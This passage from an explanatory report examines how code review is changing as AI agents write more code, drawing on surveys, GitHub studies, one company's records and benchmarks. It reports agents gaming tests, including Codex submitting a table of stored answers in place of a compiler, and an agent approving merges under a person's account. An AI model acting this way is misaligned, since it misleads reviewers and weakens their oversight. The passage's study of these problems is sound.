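Fixing the context is a small correction loop that is much quicker than retraining. Sumner needed one edit and a few hours, but the edit protected only his project and left the model unchanged. The more serious problem is that somebody has to notice the mistake first. A programmer who has stopped reading code depends on failed tests, crashes and comments from AI reviewers. A successful cheat passes the tests and may not cause a crash for a long time.

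### What programmers argue about review

*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) examines what programmers think agents are doing to code review. The researchers collected 38,709 web articles and Reddit threads, kept those from 2025 or 2026 that were about code review, and drew a random sample of 3,100. An AI model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, labelled the claims in each document three times, once neutrally, once looking for harm to review and once looking for benefits. It attached a quotation to every label. From nearly 5,000 labels, the researchers then built by hand a diagram of 26 factors and 67 relationships between them.

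Much of the diagram concerns how closely reviewers read. The programmers say agents produce more code than reviewers can handle, so reviewers skim. AI-generated code also tends to look polished, which makes reviewers less wary and faults harder to see. Nobody can explain why the code is the way it is, so reviewers have to work out what it is for as well as whether it is correct. Skimming makes later reviews worse, because people who don't read the code closely never understand the codebase. Some programmers, however, say they have learned to distrust AI-generated code and read it more slowly than a colleague's.

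Programmers disagree about three of the 67 relationships: whether fully automated review makes code better or worse, whether it makes code more or less secure, and whether formal review rules delay changes. Agarwal and colleagues think the delay depends on the rules, because requiring human approval only for risky changes can speed up a team's work, while requiring it for every change slows the work down.

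Agarwal and colleagues say they studied argument, not verified practice. Some of the documents may be adverts for review tools, and an AI may have written others. They began the project because their own repository data supported opposite conclusions depending on how they analysed it. They offer the diagram as a set of claims for others to test. The diagram can't show how common skimming is or how many cheats skimming lets through.

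### Who pays for the reading

Agents make pull requests easy to produce, but reviewers still have to work out whether they are any good. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, asked 239 practitioners in 31 countries how they deal with this. They recruited through LinkedIn and by emailing developers on established open-source projects, some of which were already receiving agents' pull requests. Of the respondents, 78% had reviewed at least ten AI-authored pull requests, and nearly half had reviewed more than 40.

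About 78% of respondents said they had more pull requests to review since AI-authored ones became common. Few wanted to ban AI-authored pull requests, but most set conditions before they would start reading. Two thirds wanted the automated tests to pass first, 57% wanted a clear description, and 42% wanted evidence that a known person would maintain the code. 65% chose a vague, generic AI-written description as a reason to postpone or skip a review, and 51% chose a very large change that the author hadn't broken up. Rahman and colleagues call the work that a poorly prepared pull request leaves to its reviewer *reviewability debt*.

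They also asked how likely respondents were to accept a change without further explanation if its automated tests had passed. The table gives the share who answered "likely" or "very likely".

| Type of change | Written by a person | Written by AI |
|---|---|---|
| Documentation | 85.4% | 66.9% |
| New tests for existing behaviour | 79.5% | 61.5% |
| Reorganised code that should behave as before | 52.3% | 19.7% |
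| Complex new feature | 11.7% | 7.5% |
| Login or security code | 8.4% | 5.4% |

The questions about people always came first, and the ones about AI put more stress on human explanation, so the true gaps may be smaller. Respondents were most cautious about security code. Yet 61.5% would probably approve new tests written by an AI without close review, although a bad test can hide faults in the code it is meant to check. One respondent had learned this from experience and now reads such tests with "maximum scrutiny", because they often miss important cases or test nothing of substance while making the code look well covered.

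Respondents disagreed about whether AI authorship should matter. Of the 128 who gave a usable answer about a contributor's effort, 17% said they judge the code regardless of how it was made, while 57% said they give more time to people who have visibly worked on a change. When they see little human work, 45% said, they stop mentoring and only audit the code. Only 13% of respondents would close a newcomer's pull request because it looked like unedited AI output. Rahman and colleagues contrast this with an earlier study of project policies, which found closure to be the most common countermeasure.

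On the whole, Rahman's respondents describe themselves as becoming stricter, while the programmers in Agarwal's sample describe review as getting shallower. The difference may be partly because Rahman and colleagues asked people about their own conduct, while many of the quotations in Agarwal's study are about other reviewers, such as tired colleagues or seniors who approve anything that looks tidy. Rahman and colleagues acknowledge that respondents may have given answers that made them look good. Both descriptions could also be true of the same person, who demands passing tests and a good description and then skims the diff.

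Rahman and colleagues asked respondents for one change they would make to their team's rules, and some suggested a practice much like the one Cherny describes. One team already updates its agent's instruction file whenever a review comment leads to a meaningful change in the code. Other suggestions included limiting how many AI-authored pull requests one person can have open and sending risky changes to a specialist. None of the six kinds of rule the researchers identified involves reporting the agent's mistakes to the model's developer.

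## Public repositories: how often people review agents' changes

Surveys depend on what developers are willing to admit, but GitHub, the dominant site for hosting code, records what they did, including who submitted each pull request, who approved it, what people wrote about it and when someone merged it. Researchers can use these records to measure coverage, meaning the share of pull requests that somebody reviewed. Attention, or how closely the reviewer read, is much harder to measure because the records don't show what reviewers read.

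A reviewer can approve a pull request with one click and no comment. Such a *silent approval* may follow careful reading or no reading at all. A *substantive review* includes at least one written comment, which is somewhat better evidence that the reviewer looked at the code. Researchers disagree on whether to count silent approvals as reviews, so their results differ a lot.

### Agents' pull requests in popular projects

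*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 pull requests that coding agents had submitted to popular GitHub repositories. Of these, 61.38% had no recorded review, 22.7% had comments only from AI reviewers, and 15.9% had at least one comment from a person. AI agents wrote 71.58% of the 39,122 review comments.

Many of the human comments weren't reviews. Duma and colleagues sorted them with text-matching rules, which agreed with manual labels on 96.5% of the 800 comments they checked. About 28% were instructions to an agent, such as telling it to fix a failed check, and 7% were commands to other automated tools. They counted the remaining 65% as human review, although these include remarks like "thanks" and "lgtm" (looks good to me). Even so, human review makes up only 18% of all comments on the agents' pull requests. However, some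 people who gave an agent an instruction had probably read its code and found a fault.

These numbers look less alarming when compared with those for pull requests by people. For some repositories, Duma and colleagues had pull requests by both agents (9,616) and people (5,574).

| In the same repositories | Agents' pull requests | People's pull requests |
|---|---|---|
| Any recorded review | 71.1% | 65.5% |
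| At least one human comment | 30.1% | 30.8% |
| Comments from people only | 5.7% | 16.5% |
| Comments from AI only | 41.0% | 34.7% |
| Share of all comments written by AI | 72.5% | 55.9% |
| Share of human comments that instruct an agent | 25.9% | 1.6% |

People commented about equally often on agents' and humans' pull requests. On agents' pull requests, they were more likely to comment alongside an AI reviewer, and about a quarter of their comments were instructions to an agent. Duma and colleagues did not adjust for the size or difficulty of the changes, and agents may have had easier tasks.

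Whether a pull request gets reviewed seems to depend more on the repository than on whether a person or an agent wrote it. Outside the shared repositories, 74% of agents' pull requests had no recorded review and only 10% had a human comment. Duma and colleagues don't explain this difference, but it may be because many of these projects have a single maintainer, with no colleague to review changes.

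They warn that a maintainer may read a pull request without commenting. They could not identify such cases, so they counted every pull request without comments as unreviewed, including those with a silent approval. The 61.38% is therefore the share of pull requests without comments, and people may have read some of those changes carefully.

### Repositories of AI developers

Bodkin and colleagues found a much more reassuring rate of review. They collected the data to support their proposal for audits of whether researchers understand AI-written work, so they had some interest in finding a decline. They studied 2,135 repositories from 224 organisations that develop AI, comparing the first quarter of 2024, before coding agents were common, with the nine months from October 2025 to June 2026. They included only merged pull requests, and counted one as reviewed if someone other than the author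 had formally reviewed it within eight weeks, with or without a comment.

The review rate for pull requests with no detected AI use was 77% to 78% in early 2024 and then stayed between 78% and 82%. The rate for AI-assisted pull requests varied from 62% to 79%, and the median gap between the two groups was 8.1 percentage points. The gap disappears when repositories are weighted by their number of regular contributors. In June 2026, for example, the weighted rates were 78.1% with AI and 78.2% without.

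Weighting repositories by their number of contributors can change the overall review rate. Suppose one repository has ten contributors and another has two, and each merges 100 AI-assisted pull requests. People review 80 of them in the first repository and 50 in the second. Pooling all 200 gives a review rate of 65%. Weighting by contributors gives (10 × 80% + 2 × 50%) / 12 = 75%, because the smaller team's repository counts for less.

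The pooled rate better shows how much unreviewed code enters these projects, while the weighted rate is closer to what a typical contributor's team does. Together they suggest that most teams review AI-assisted changes about as often as other changes, and that the gap comes from repositories with few contributors that merge many AI-assisted changes.

Bodkin and colleagues separately grouped 42 bulk-submitting accounts, each of which had merged at least 300 pull requests in one of the quarters they studied. People reviewed about half of this group's pull requests in early 2024, but under 30% from February 2026 and 19.8% in June. Much of the fall comes from repositories that became active later. In the 332 repositories that were active in all four quarters, the rate was about 40%. The group is defined only by volume, so some of these accounts may submit routine updates that need little review.

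The bulk accounts' share of merged pull requests grew from 4.7% in early 2024 to 15.2% in the second quarter of 2026. Over the same period, the review rate across all three groups fell from about 76% to 69%. Pull requests merged without a human review rose from roughly 12,000 to 45,500 a quarter, though more than twice as many repositories were active by then. The review rate fell mainly because more changes came from sources that people seldom review, not because teams stopped reviewing each other's work.

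### Why the two studies give different pictures

| | Duma and colleagues | Bodkin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Projects | Repositories with at least 100 stars (users' bookmarks) | Repositories of organisations that develop AI |
| Pull requests | Submitted, whether or not anyone merged them | Merged only |
| AI use | Pull requests labelled as an agent's work | Any traceable AI use |
| Weighting | Every pull request counts equally | Both pooled and weighted by contributors |
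| What counts as review | A written comment, by a person or an AI | A formal review by another person, even without a comment |

The difference probably comes mostly from how each study defines review. Apart from the bulk accounts, only 20% to 26% of the pull requests in Bodkin's data had a human comment on a line of code, which is not far from the 30% with any human comment in Duma's shared repositories. Most of the human reviews behind Bodkin's 80% figure included no comment on a specific line. Some of those reviews may still have been substantive, because Bodkin and colleagues left out the summary text that a reviewer can attach to an approval.

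The two teams also differ in whom they count as a reviewer. When an agent submits a pull request from its own account, the person who gave it the task counts as a reviewer, so one person can both request the change and approve it. If a developer submits AI-written code under their own name, Bodkin and colleagues count it as reviewed only after a coworker approves it.

Neither team can reliably identify all AI-written code. Bodkin and colleagues searched for labels that AI tools leave in the project's history, agents' accounts, and branch names that certain tools use. They found AI use in 17% of pull requests by the second quarter of 2026, and call this a minimum. Some tools leave no label by default, and a common way of merging changes erases the labels. Among developers who contributed regularly throughout, even those with no detected AI use submitted 2.3 times as much code as in early 2024,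 so many of them were probably using AI too. If so, the 2026 comparison between AI-assisted and other changes has AI-assisted changes in both groups. The comparison with early 2024 is more useful, although developers already had chatbots and autocomplete then.

The age of the data may also matter. Duma and colleagues used a dataset first described in July 2025, when agents that submit their own pull requests were new. Agarwal and colleagues give some evidence that habits have changed since. Among repositories with agents' pull requests, the share that merged all of them without review fell from 34% in May 2025 to 13% in February 2026. They counted each repository once, so a few huge projects could not dominate the result. They also found that agents' pull requests had a lower median time to merge than people's in every month. Reviewers may have read them less carefully, or the changes may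 have been simpler.

The review coverage in Bodkin's data looks ample for noticing that a model cheats. In June 2026 people formally reviewed about 6,900 AI-assisted pull requests in these repositories. If 1% of them contained a cheat and reviewers recognised only one in ten, they would have spotted about seven that month, though they might have spotted none if they mostly clicked approve without reading.

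### Fewer comments on more code

Bodkin and colleagues estimated reviewers' attention by counting human comments per thousand changed lines in the pull requests that people had reviewed. The rate was 3.96 in early 2024. By June 2026 it had fallen to 1.82 (46% of the earlier level) for pull requests with no detected AI use and to 1.44 (36%) for AI-assisted ones. The fall was nearly as large in the 332 repositories that were active throughout, so new repositories don't explain it.

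In their monthly totals, the average reviewed pull request with no detected AI use grew from 366 changed lines to 603, while comments on it fell from about 1.45 to 1.1. Comments would have risen to 2.4 if they had kept pace with size. AI-assisted pull requests averaged 772 lines and also had about 1.1 comments. The decline in comments per changed line was therefore due more to larger pull requests than to fewer comments.

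If reviewers had read every line as carefully as before and found as much to say about it, the rate should have stayed the same. The time this would take is a reason to doubt that they read as carefully. At 200 lines an hour, the pace of Kemerer and Paulk's careful reviewers, 366 lines take a little under two hours and 603 take three. A few enormous changes raise these averages, but reviewers typically had more to read too, since the median regular contributor submitted 183% more code than in early 2024. This fits the skimming that Agarwal's programmers described.

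There are other explanations. Reviewers may have found less to comment on because tests and AI reviewers had already caught the obvious problems. The line counts include generated files and code copied from other projects, which few people read line by line, and agents tend to write more code than people do for the same job. People may always have commented less per line on large changes. Some reviewers may also now ask an agent to fix the faults they find instead of commenting on the pull request.

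People probably read the average line less carefully than they did in 2024, but these records can't show how much less. Bodkin and colleagues treat such measures as a reason to investigate further, and say that neither a stable rate nor a falling one proves anything about understanding. A reviewer can also comment on the wording of an error message and miss a cheat in the code next to it.

Only 3% to 7% of the bulk accounts' merged pull requests had any human comment on a line of code. If an agent behind one of these accounts repeated the same cheat across many changes, few people would have a chance to notice.

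### From code written to software released

If agents write much more code and people still check it, the checking should slow development somewhere before the software reaches users. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (2026), Demirer, Musolff and Yang looked for this slowdown in the records of more than 100,000 GitHub developers, combined with Microsoft's data on who used its AI tools. They matched each developer who adopted a tool with one who had been similarly active a year earlier, and compared how their output changed over the following months.

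The researchers distinguished autocomplete, which suggests code as a developer types, from interactive agents, which work alongside the developer, and autonomous agents, which complete a task alone. The table shows the estimated increases 21 to 30 weeks after adoption. A commit is a saved set of related changes, and a release is a version of the software packaged for use.

| Measure | Interactive agents alone | All three kinds of tool combined |
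|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 741% | about 1,630% |
| Commits | 109% | 180% |
| Pull requests created | 65.5% | about 150% |
| Projects worked on | 25.5% | 50% |
| Releases | 20.3% | 30% |

News reports on the paper differ because writers took figures from different columns. Quartz (2026) reported 741% more lines and 20% more releases, while MIT Sloan, Demirer's business school, reported up to 180% more coding activity and 30% more releases. All four figures are in the paper, but Quartz's two leave out autocomplete and autonomous agents.

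Demirer and colleagues attribute the shrinking gains to the steps that still need people. In their model, each stage of production combines the previous stage's output with further human effort, such as review. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one can replace the other. Above 1, plenty of code can make up for scarce human effort, while near 0 the two have to grow together. They estimate it at 0.25, which, combined with their other estimates, implies that even unlimited output at one stage raises the next stage's output by at most about 59% if the human effort there stays the same.

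They fitted those values to autocomplete, which helps only with writing code. When they applied the same values to interactive agents, the model's predicted gains in files, commits and pull requests were about two thirds too low, presumably because agents also help with later steps. They expect the bottleneck to move to later steps as agents improve.

One would expect review to slow work between pull requests and releases, since Demirer and colleagues count a pull request when somebody creates it. But they did not measure review, and the delay could equally come from testing, from deciding what to build, or from teams that release on a fixed schedule however much new code they have. The figure for releases is also the least certain. It covers only developers who had released something in the weeks before adopting a tool, and of the three interactive tools studied separately, only Claude Code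 showed a clear increase in releases.

A small rise in releases also doesn't mean that people read the extra code. For interactive agents, the estimates imply about seven times as many changed lines per release, so a reviewer who checks each release before it goes out would have about seven times as much to read. This figure is very rough because the two averages behind it come from different groups of developers.

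Users may not find the faults that reviewers miss, either. Demirer and colleagues found that the number of new iPhone apps rose from 30,000–50,000 a month before spring 2025 to about 100,000 in April 2026, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not increase. The share of new apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months grew from about 79% to 86%. An app with very few users can do little harm, but a cheat in its code could go unnoticed for a long time.

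## One company's review records before and after its engineers adopted agents

Demirer and colleagues suspected that human steps such as review were holding up releases, but they had not measured review. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (published July 2026, revised November 2026), He, Agarwal and colleagues measured it at one mid-sized software company. The study covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set engineers the goal of using AI to double the number of pull requests each merged.

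### Comparing developers with their earlier selves

The company's developers started using AI coding tools in different months. Of the 564 who were active for at least three months, 113 never started, according to the tools' usage logs. He and colleagues could therefore compare each adopter's output before and after adoption, and use developers who had not started to estimate how that output would have changed without the tools.

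Suppose a developer opened 20 pull requests a month before she started using AI and 26 a month afterwards, while colleagues who didn't use AI went from 20 to 22. Something other than AI must have caused their increase, perhaps the new target or the time of year. The comparison therefore counts only her increase beyond theirs as the effect of AI, which is 26 against 22, or about 18%.

This works only if, without AI, her output would have changed in step with her colleagues'. Developers' output was flat in the months before they adopted AI, which supports the assumption. But nobody chose at random which developers would use AI, and if a developer began working longer hours in the same month she started using it, AI would look more effective than it was. He and colleagues estimate that extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain.

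Their preferred estimate is that AI had raised a typical adopter's output by 46% at the level of use reached in April 2026. Two stricter methods, which compare adopters only with people who hadn't yet started, gave average gains of 14% and 18%, and neither was statistically significant at the usual 5% level. So AI probably increased output, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

The total increase is much clearer. The average active developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. The median pull request also grew, from 35 changed lines to 61, so developers don't seem to have reached the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces.

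### How review changed

The number of pull requests at the company grew 3.1-fold from early 2025, while the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer's load roughly doubled. The average pull request also got longer, so the number of changed lines per reviewer grew about 2.3-fold.

The share of pull requests with any human review fell from 89% to 68%. The share with a substantive review fell from about 39% to 21%, while the share approved silently stayed at around half. The share reviewed by AI rose from about 19% to 84%.

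The number of pull requests grew so much that the counts changed differently from the shares. The table scales the counts so that the total is 100 pull requests at the start and 310 at the end. The counts are approximate because they combine rounded shares with the growth in volume.

| Human review | Share before | Share at the end | Count before | Count at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least one written comment | 39% | 21% | 39 | 65 |
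| Silent approval only | 50% | 47% | 50 | 146 |
| None | 11% | 32% | 11 | 99 |

People commented on about two thirds more pull requests than before, so the company may well have become more likely to notice a common cheat. But the number of pull requests that no person reviewed grew ninefold, which makes human review less reliable for stopping every harmful change.

The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month both before and after the change, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. If a cheat appeared in 5% of changes, a reviewer would have to read 45 of them to have a 90% chance of seeing it, which would take 15 months at three a month. Fifteen colleagues could read that many in a month, but they would have to tell each other about anything odd. Reviewers may also read some changes carefully and approve them without comment, so three a month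 may be an underestimate.

Close human review also didn't get faster. Before volume rose sharply, nine in ten pull requests with a human comment went from first commit to merge within about 63 hours. That time peaked at 114 hours and was still around 73 in 2026. For all pull requests, the equivalent figure peaked near 66 hours and then fell because the company sent fewer of them through close human review. Late in the study, it began using AI review and automatic approval for some changes.

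These review figures are company-wide and don't include the comparison between adopters and their colleagues, so other changes at the company could have contributed to the fall in human review. But the growth in volume is the most likely main cause, given the timing and the doubled load.

### How reviewers treated changes labelled as AI-written

The company labels pull requests that AI created. These made up 30% of all pull requests over the whole study and about 90% by the end. The study compared them with other pull requests by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size. After the target was set, AI-labelled pull requests received about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to go from the first human review to the merge. They were about as likely as the others to get a human review and went through as many rounds of revision.

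He and colleagues interpret this as a sign that reviewers engaged more closely. It is decent evidence that reviewers weren't approving changes without scrutiny just because an AI had written them, and it is consistent with what some programmers in Agarwal's sample said, that they read AI-written code more slowly. But the 20% is elapsed time, which includes waiting, so reviewers may not have spent any longer reading.

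The result is also compatible with shallower review overall. If reviewers had halved their comments on every change in a given month, the relative difference between AI-labelled and other changes that month would have stayed the same. AI-labelled changes could therefore have received slightly more attention than other changes from the same month while the average change received less than it used to.

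The labels are another weakness. The company decides which pull requests to label, and the labelled ones may differ from the rest in difficulty or risk in ways that size doesn't capture. Of the 113 developers who never used AI according to the usage logs, 36 had submitted at least one AI-labelled pull request.

### What flat revert rates show

A *revert* is a change that undoes an earlier one. The share of the company's pull requests that were reverts fell slightly. It would probably have risen if weaker review were letting through many more broken changes. Reverts per developer rose to 1.4 times the earlier number at April 2026 levels of AI use, but all pull requests rose 1.8 times.

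Many teams repair a fault with a new change instead of undoing the old one, as Sumner's team did when it fixed the 19 known regressions in Bun and kept the port. He et al. therefore also checked for *follow-up fixes* by looking at whether the author of each merged pull request opened a bug fix in the same repository within 7 or 14 days.

Within a week of an AI-labelled pull request, authors were about five percentage points more likely to open a fix, but also about five points more likely to open a new feature, which suggests they were simply busier. After the researchers' adjustments, the difference between the two effects was 0.3 points at 7 days and 0.6 points at 14 days, and neither was distinguishable from zero.

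Together with the revert rate, this is reasonable evidence that quality didn't suddenly collapse. If AI-written changes had started breaking the product every day, developers would have had to undo or repair them, and some of that work would appear in these records.

This comparison could easily miss smaller problems. About 45% of pull requests had a follow-up fix within a week anyway, usually with no known connection to the original change. The seven-day difference has a margin of error of about two percentage points either way. If 1% of AI-labelled changes contained a cheat, and authors repaired every one within a week, the result would look much the same.

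Bug fixes also grew faster than other work. At April 2026 levels of AI use, each developer opened 2.6 times as many bug fixes as before and 2.1 times as many new features. Developers may have been clearing old bugs they never had time for, or repairing faults in new AI-written code. The researchers had no access to the company's issue tracker and couldn't tell which.

The revert measure is also limited because it counts changes that undo something without identifying what they undo. AI-labelled pull requests were nearly seven percentage points less likely to be reverts after the target was set, but this means only that developers seldom used AI to write reverts. It doesn't show that they reverted AI-written code less often. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) examined which pull requests were later reverted in public repositories, and found that people reverted those by OpenAI's Codex about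 half as often as those written by people.

Even if every revert were correctly linked to its cause, reverts would not reveal the faults that matter most for catching cheats, because developers undo a change only after somebody notices a problem and traces it back. The delivery function that charges nothing for a 2 kilogram parcel passes its tests, and customers who get free delivery are unlikely to complain, so it could stay in the code for months without causing a revert or a fix. The same is true of any change that passes its tests and looks plausible but doesn't do what it was supposed to do.

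Less reading could even lower the revert rate, because reviewers who know the code are among the people who notice faults after a merge, and those who read less may notice fewer of them. A flat rate could mean that quality held up, or that quality and the ability to notice problems declined together. He and colleagues acknowledge that their measures cover a short period and miss undetected defects, service incidents and code that has become harder to maintain.

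### Evidence from other companies

The company was also well suited to adopting agents. It did not cap spending on AI tools, and many of its repositories were new. Adopting AI raised output by 44% in repositories created since 2022, compared with a statistically uncertain 12% in older ones. A company with mostly old code might see a smaller increase in output, which would put less pressure on its reviewers, though its changes might be harder to review.

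The most substantial other study is *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026). Newman, Bird and colleagues interviewed 24 developers at a large multinational software company and surveyed 2,590 more in July and August 2026. They asked people about review but did not analyse review records. Only 9% of those invited to take the survey responded, so it may overrepresent people with strong feelings about review.

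Their results mostly agree with He's. Of the respondents, 56% said keeping up with the volume of reviews had become harder since AI-assisted coding began, and 22% said it had become easier. 47% said they more often reviewed less thoroughly than they wanted to, and 19% said they did so less often. One interviewee said of impatient authors that "they want an approval, they don't want a review".

Among respondents, 40% also reported seeing subtly wrong code more often, and 26% less often. Revert rates can miss such faults. One interviewee described an AI-written fix that solved the intended problem but broke how nearly everyone viewed their mail. The team noticed only after merging it.

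Some answers were more encouraging. Respondents saw no clear increase in pull requests merged without a review they had wanted to give, and 71% said their reviewing had shifted towards larger questions such as design and intent. Slightly more respondents said repeated mistakes had become rarer than said they had become more common. The interviewees, whom the researchers chose mostly for their heavy review loads, were gloomier. One had blocked a pull request and received a very similar one a month later. This is a bad sign for the correction loop, because the reviewer's correction hadn't reached the agent.

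Faros AI, which sells analytics tools to developers, compared periods of low and high AI use among 22,000 developers at many organisations. *What Will Replace Pull Requests?* (2026) reports that Faros found a 441.5% rise in median time in review and a 31.3% rise in merges without any review. These changes are in the same direction as He's results, but the company-level comparison can't separate the effect of AI from that of other changes.

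Honeycomb's *30 to 70 PRs a Day* reports some of the incident data that He and colleagues lacked. Honeycomb sells software for monitoring other software, so it is well placed to notice its own failures. Its merges on the busiest weekdays rose from about 30 to 74, and its incidents grew roughly in proportion. Each change was apparently about as safe as before, which fits a flat revert rate, but the company had many more incidents. If the failure rate per change stays the same, incidents will keep rising with the number of changes, and Anthropic says its merges per day have grown more than tenfold.

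A small case raises doubts about what counts as human review in any of these records. In *Who Approved This?*, Manji (2026) examined his own three-person engineering team at a financial technology startup. From 3 October 2026, all 263 merges into the main codebase, excluding routine bot updates, had an approval from an account other than the code author's. In 71 of them (27%), the only valid approval came from an agent using Manji's account. GitHub recorded these as ordinary approvals by him. He had decided some of them himself and left others to agents, but kept no record of which.

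He and colleagues screened out automated accounts by their names, email addresses and behaviour, but this might miss an agent using a person's login. AI may also have written some of the comments that reviewers posted under their own names. Among 996 of Newman's respondents who described how they use AI for review, 46% had it generate comments and chose which to post, and 23% had it post comments automatically. If reviewers at the company did the same under their own names, people read even less of the code than the 68% and 21% suggest.

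## Benchmarks: what passes the tests when nobody reads the code

Company records can't show how many changes pass their tests without doing the job, because nobody has worked out what each change should have done. Benchmark designers have worked this out, or can at least write extra tests that the agent never sees. This lets them measure how much passing tests overstate what the code can do, and in a few cases compare the test results with a person's reading of the same code.

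### How SpecBench works

Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, start from the premise that tests are the only check left on agents' code. Their benchmark has 30 systems-programming tasks, meaning software that other programs depend on. The smallest is a parser for the data format JSON, about 1,500 lines long in the researchers' reference version. The largest is an operating-system kernel of about 110,000 lines. Each task runs as follows:

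1. The agent gets a written specification, starter code with placeholders, and visible tests that each check one feature.
2. It writes code, runs the visible tests and revises, many times over.
3. The researchers run held-out tests that combine the same features.
4. They subtract one pass rate from the other.

gap = visible pass rate − held-out pass rate

For a database, the visible tests separately check joining two tables, grouping the rows and filtering the groups. A held-out test might do all three in one query. This adds no new requirement, because the specification says that people will combine features. The held-out tests are also possible to pass, because the reference version passes both sets. A program that passes 58 of 60 visible tests (97%) and 54 of 90 held-out tests (60%) has a gap of 37 percentage points.

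Agents of every kind passed nearly all the visible tests but did much worse on the held-out ones. For Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.6, the gap was roughly 43 to 48 points, depending on which of three outer programs repeatedly prompted the agent and selected the draft it should continue from. The choice of program mattered more for OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.2-Codex, and the gap was largest with the program that always kept the draft with the best visible score. That program did comparatively well with OpenCode, an open-source agent that the researchers ran with models from DeepSeek, Qwen, Moonshot and MiniMax.

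Stronger models generally had smaller gaps, but even the strongest had one. The researchers measured strength by MMLU, a general-knowledge exam, which is an odd measure for programming. Giving agents more attempts didn't reliably shrink the gaps. The typical gap never reached zero, and the worst gaps often grew as the agents kept revising.

### Bigger programs have bigger gaps

According to the abstract, the gap grows by 28 percentage points for every tenfold increase in code size, but the abstract doesn't specify which gap. In the body of the paper, the figure is about 27 points and refers to the 90th percentile, the gap that only one run in ten exceeds, so it describes bad runs rather than typical ones. Zhao and colleagues report that the average gap also rises with size.

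The relationship is logarithmic:

rise in gap = 27 × log₁₀(new size / old size)

If one run in ten has a gap above 15 points on a 5,000-line task, one in ten should have a gap above 42 points at 50,000 lines. Doubling the size adds about 8 points, and going from the JSON parser to the kernel adds about 50. Size is the length of the reference version, not of the agent's code. It explains only about a fifth of the variation (R² = 0.21), so it predicts individual runs poorly. Still, the worst gap was 21 points on tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks over 25,000 lines, where a program passed every visible test and no held-out ones.

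The number of tests didn't grow with the programs, though. The short tasks average 53 visible tests for 5,100 lines of code, or one for every 96 lines. The long tasks average 54 for 45,600 lines, or one for every 844. Some of the scaling may come from having fewer tests per line. SpecBench gives a similar explanation, that the ways features can interact multiply faster than the tests of single features. A team that adds tests as its code grows might see much weaker scaling. Sumner's port of Bun had more than two test comparisons for every original line, so it is a poor match for SpecBench's large tasks. Some of those tasks also have few held-out tests. The SQL database has 11, so each one changes the score by about nine percentage points.

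Zhao and colleagues added visible tests that combine features, to see whether better tests would close the gap. The gap fell from 35 points to 9 on the SQL database, rose by 25 on the C compiler, and barely changed on several other tasks. Better tests seem to help when the agent could do the work but had no sign that something was missing.

### Stored answers and missing connections

The C compiler task produced the most blatant cheat. Codex submitted a 2,900-line table of stored answers to the visible tests, which passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out tests. Earlier in the run, it had written a real 7,900-line compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out tests. The outer program discarded the compiler because the table scored higher.

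Deliberate exploits like this were rare among the programs that the researchers sorted by type. Far more of the failures were neglected edge cases or what they call *feature isolation*. In the SQL database task, agents often wrote separate code for each feature. Each piece worked alone, but the pieces didn't share what they needed to work together. The grouping code, for example, couldn't find columns that had come from a joined table. One such database passed all the visible tests but only 35% of the held-out ones. This can happen because an agent that adds one feature at a time gets a passing result after each, and a shared design doesn't improve the results until somebody combines the features.

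Whether this is reward hacking depends on whether the definition requires intent. Zhao and colleagues treat any positive gap as gaming the tests, but also write that the agents that isolated features weren't deliberately reward hacking. If a misleading score is enough, the database counts as reward hacking, but so does all human-written code that passed its tests and broke later.

Much of the gap seems to come from inability rather than from gaming the tests. Weaker models have larger gaps, and on several tasks the agents did no better when they could see tests that combined features. The stored-answer table seems better described as reward hacking, and most of the rest as unfinished work that the tests missed. On that reading, the 27 points measure how misleading a passing test report can be rather than how often agents cheat.

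An earlier study by the same team, included as an appendix, shows how much the definition of reward hacking matters. The researchers asked agents to speed up kernels and counted 73.8% of the results as reward hacking because the kernel ran faster alone but didn't speed up the training of a full model. But an honest improvement to a small part of a program could have the same result. The rates were 84.0% for Claude Opus 4.5, 81.0% for Gemini 3 Pro and 70.5% for GPT-5.1-Codex. On a second set of tasks, about algorithms, the rates for the same models were 33.3%, 43.3% and 55.7%, which reverses their order. The second set has wide margins of error, but a measure of how inclined each model is to cheat should probably be more stable.

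A person reading the diff would spot the stored-answer table within minutes, since it plainly isn't a compiler. The disconnected database is much harder to spot because each function looks correct, and the fault lies in the missing connections between them. To notice it, a reviewer has to ask how the grouping code will find a column from another table, which requires knowing how the parts of a database should fit together. Bacchelli and Bird's interviewees called this kind of understanding the hardest part of reviewing. If the agent submits each feature as its own pull request, no single diff contains the whole fault. An experienced database engineer might still catch it early, but a reviewer who skims probably won't.

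Human supervision doesn't automatically fix this. Zhao and colleagues also tested Claude's C Compiler, 186,000 lines that Claude Opus 4.6 wrote under what they describe as continuous human supervision. It passed 97.8% of the visible tests and 83.3% of the held-out ones, a gap of 14.5 points, compared with a median gap of 55 points for unsupervised agents on the same task. In nearly all its failures, it accepted an invalid program, such as one that passes three values to a function that takes two. The tests used to develop it contained only valid programs.

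The 14.5 points also make the compiler look better than it is, because 150 of the 299 held-out tests came from the suite that had guided its development and so weren't really held out. If it passed all of those, it passed only about two thirds of the others. A missing error check doesn't show up in the diff, but anyone who ran the compiler on a few broken programs would have found the problem quickly.

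### Cheating on hard tasks

SpecBench's larger tasks differ from its small ones in many ways, so *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) better isolates the effect of difficulty. It gave 13 models multi-step jobs, such as cleaning data or searching logs, in a standard and a hard version. Both versions had the same shortcuts, but the hard one required more work to complete without them, with a median of 23 tool calls (commands and file operations) instead of 12. The table shows how often some of the models took a shortcut.

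| Model | Standard version | Hard version |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.8% |
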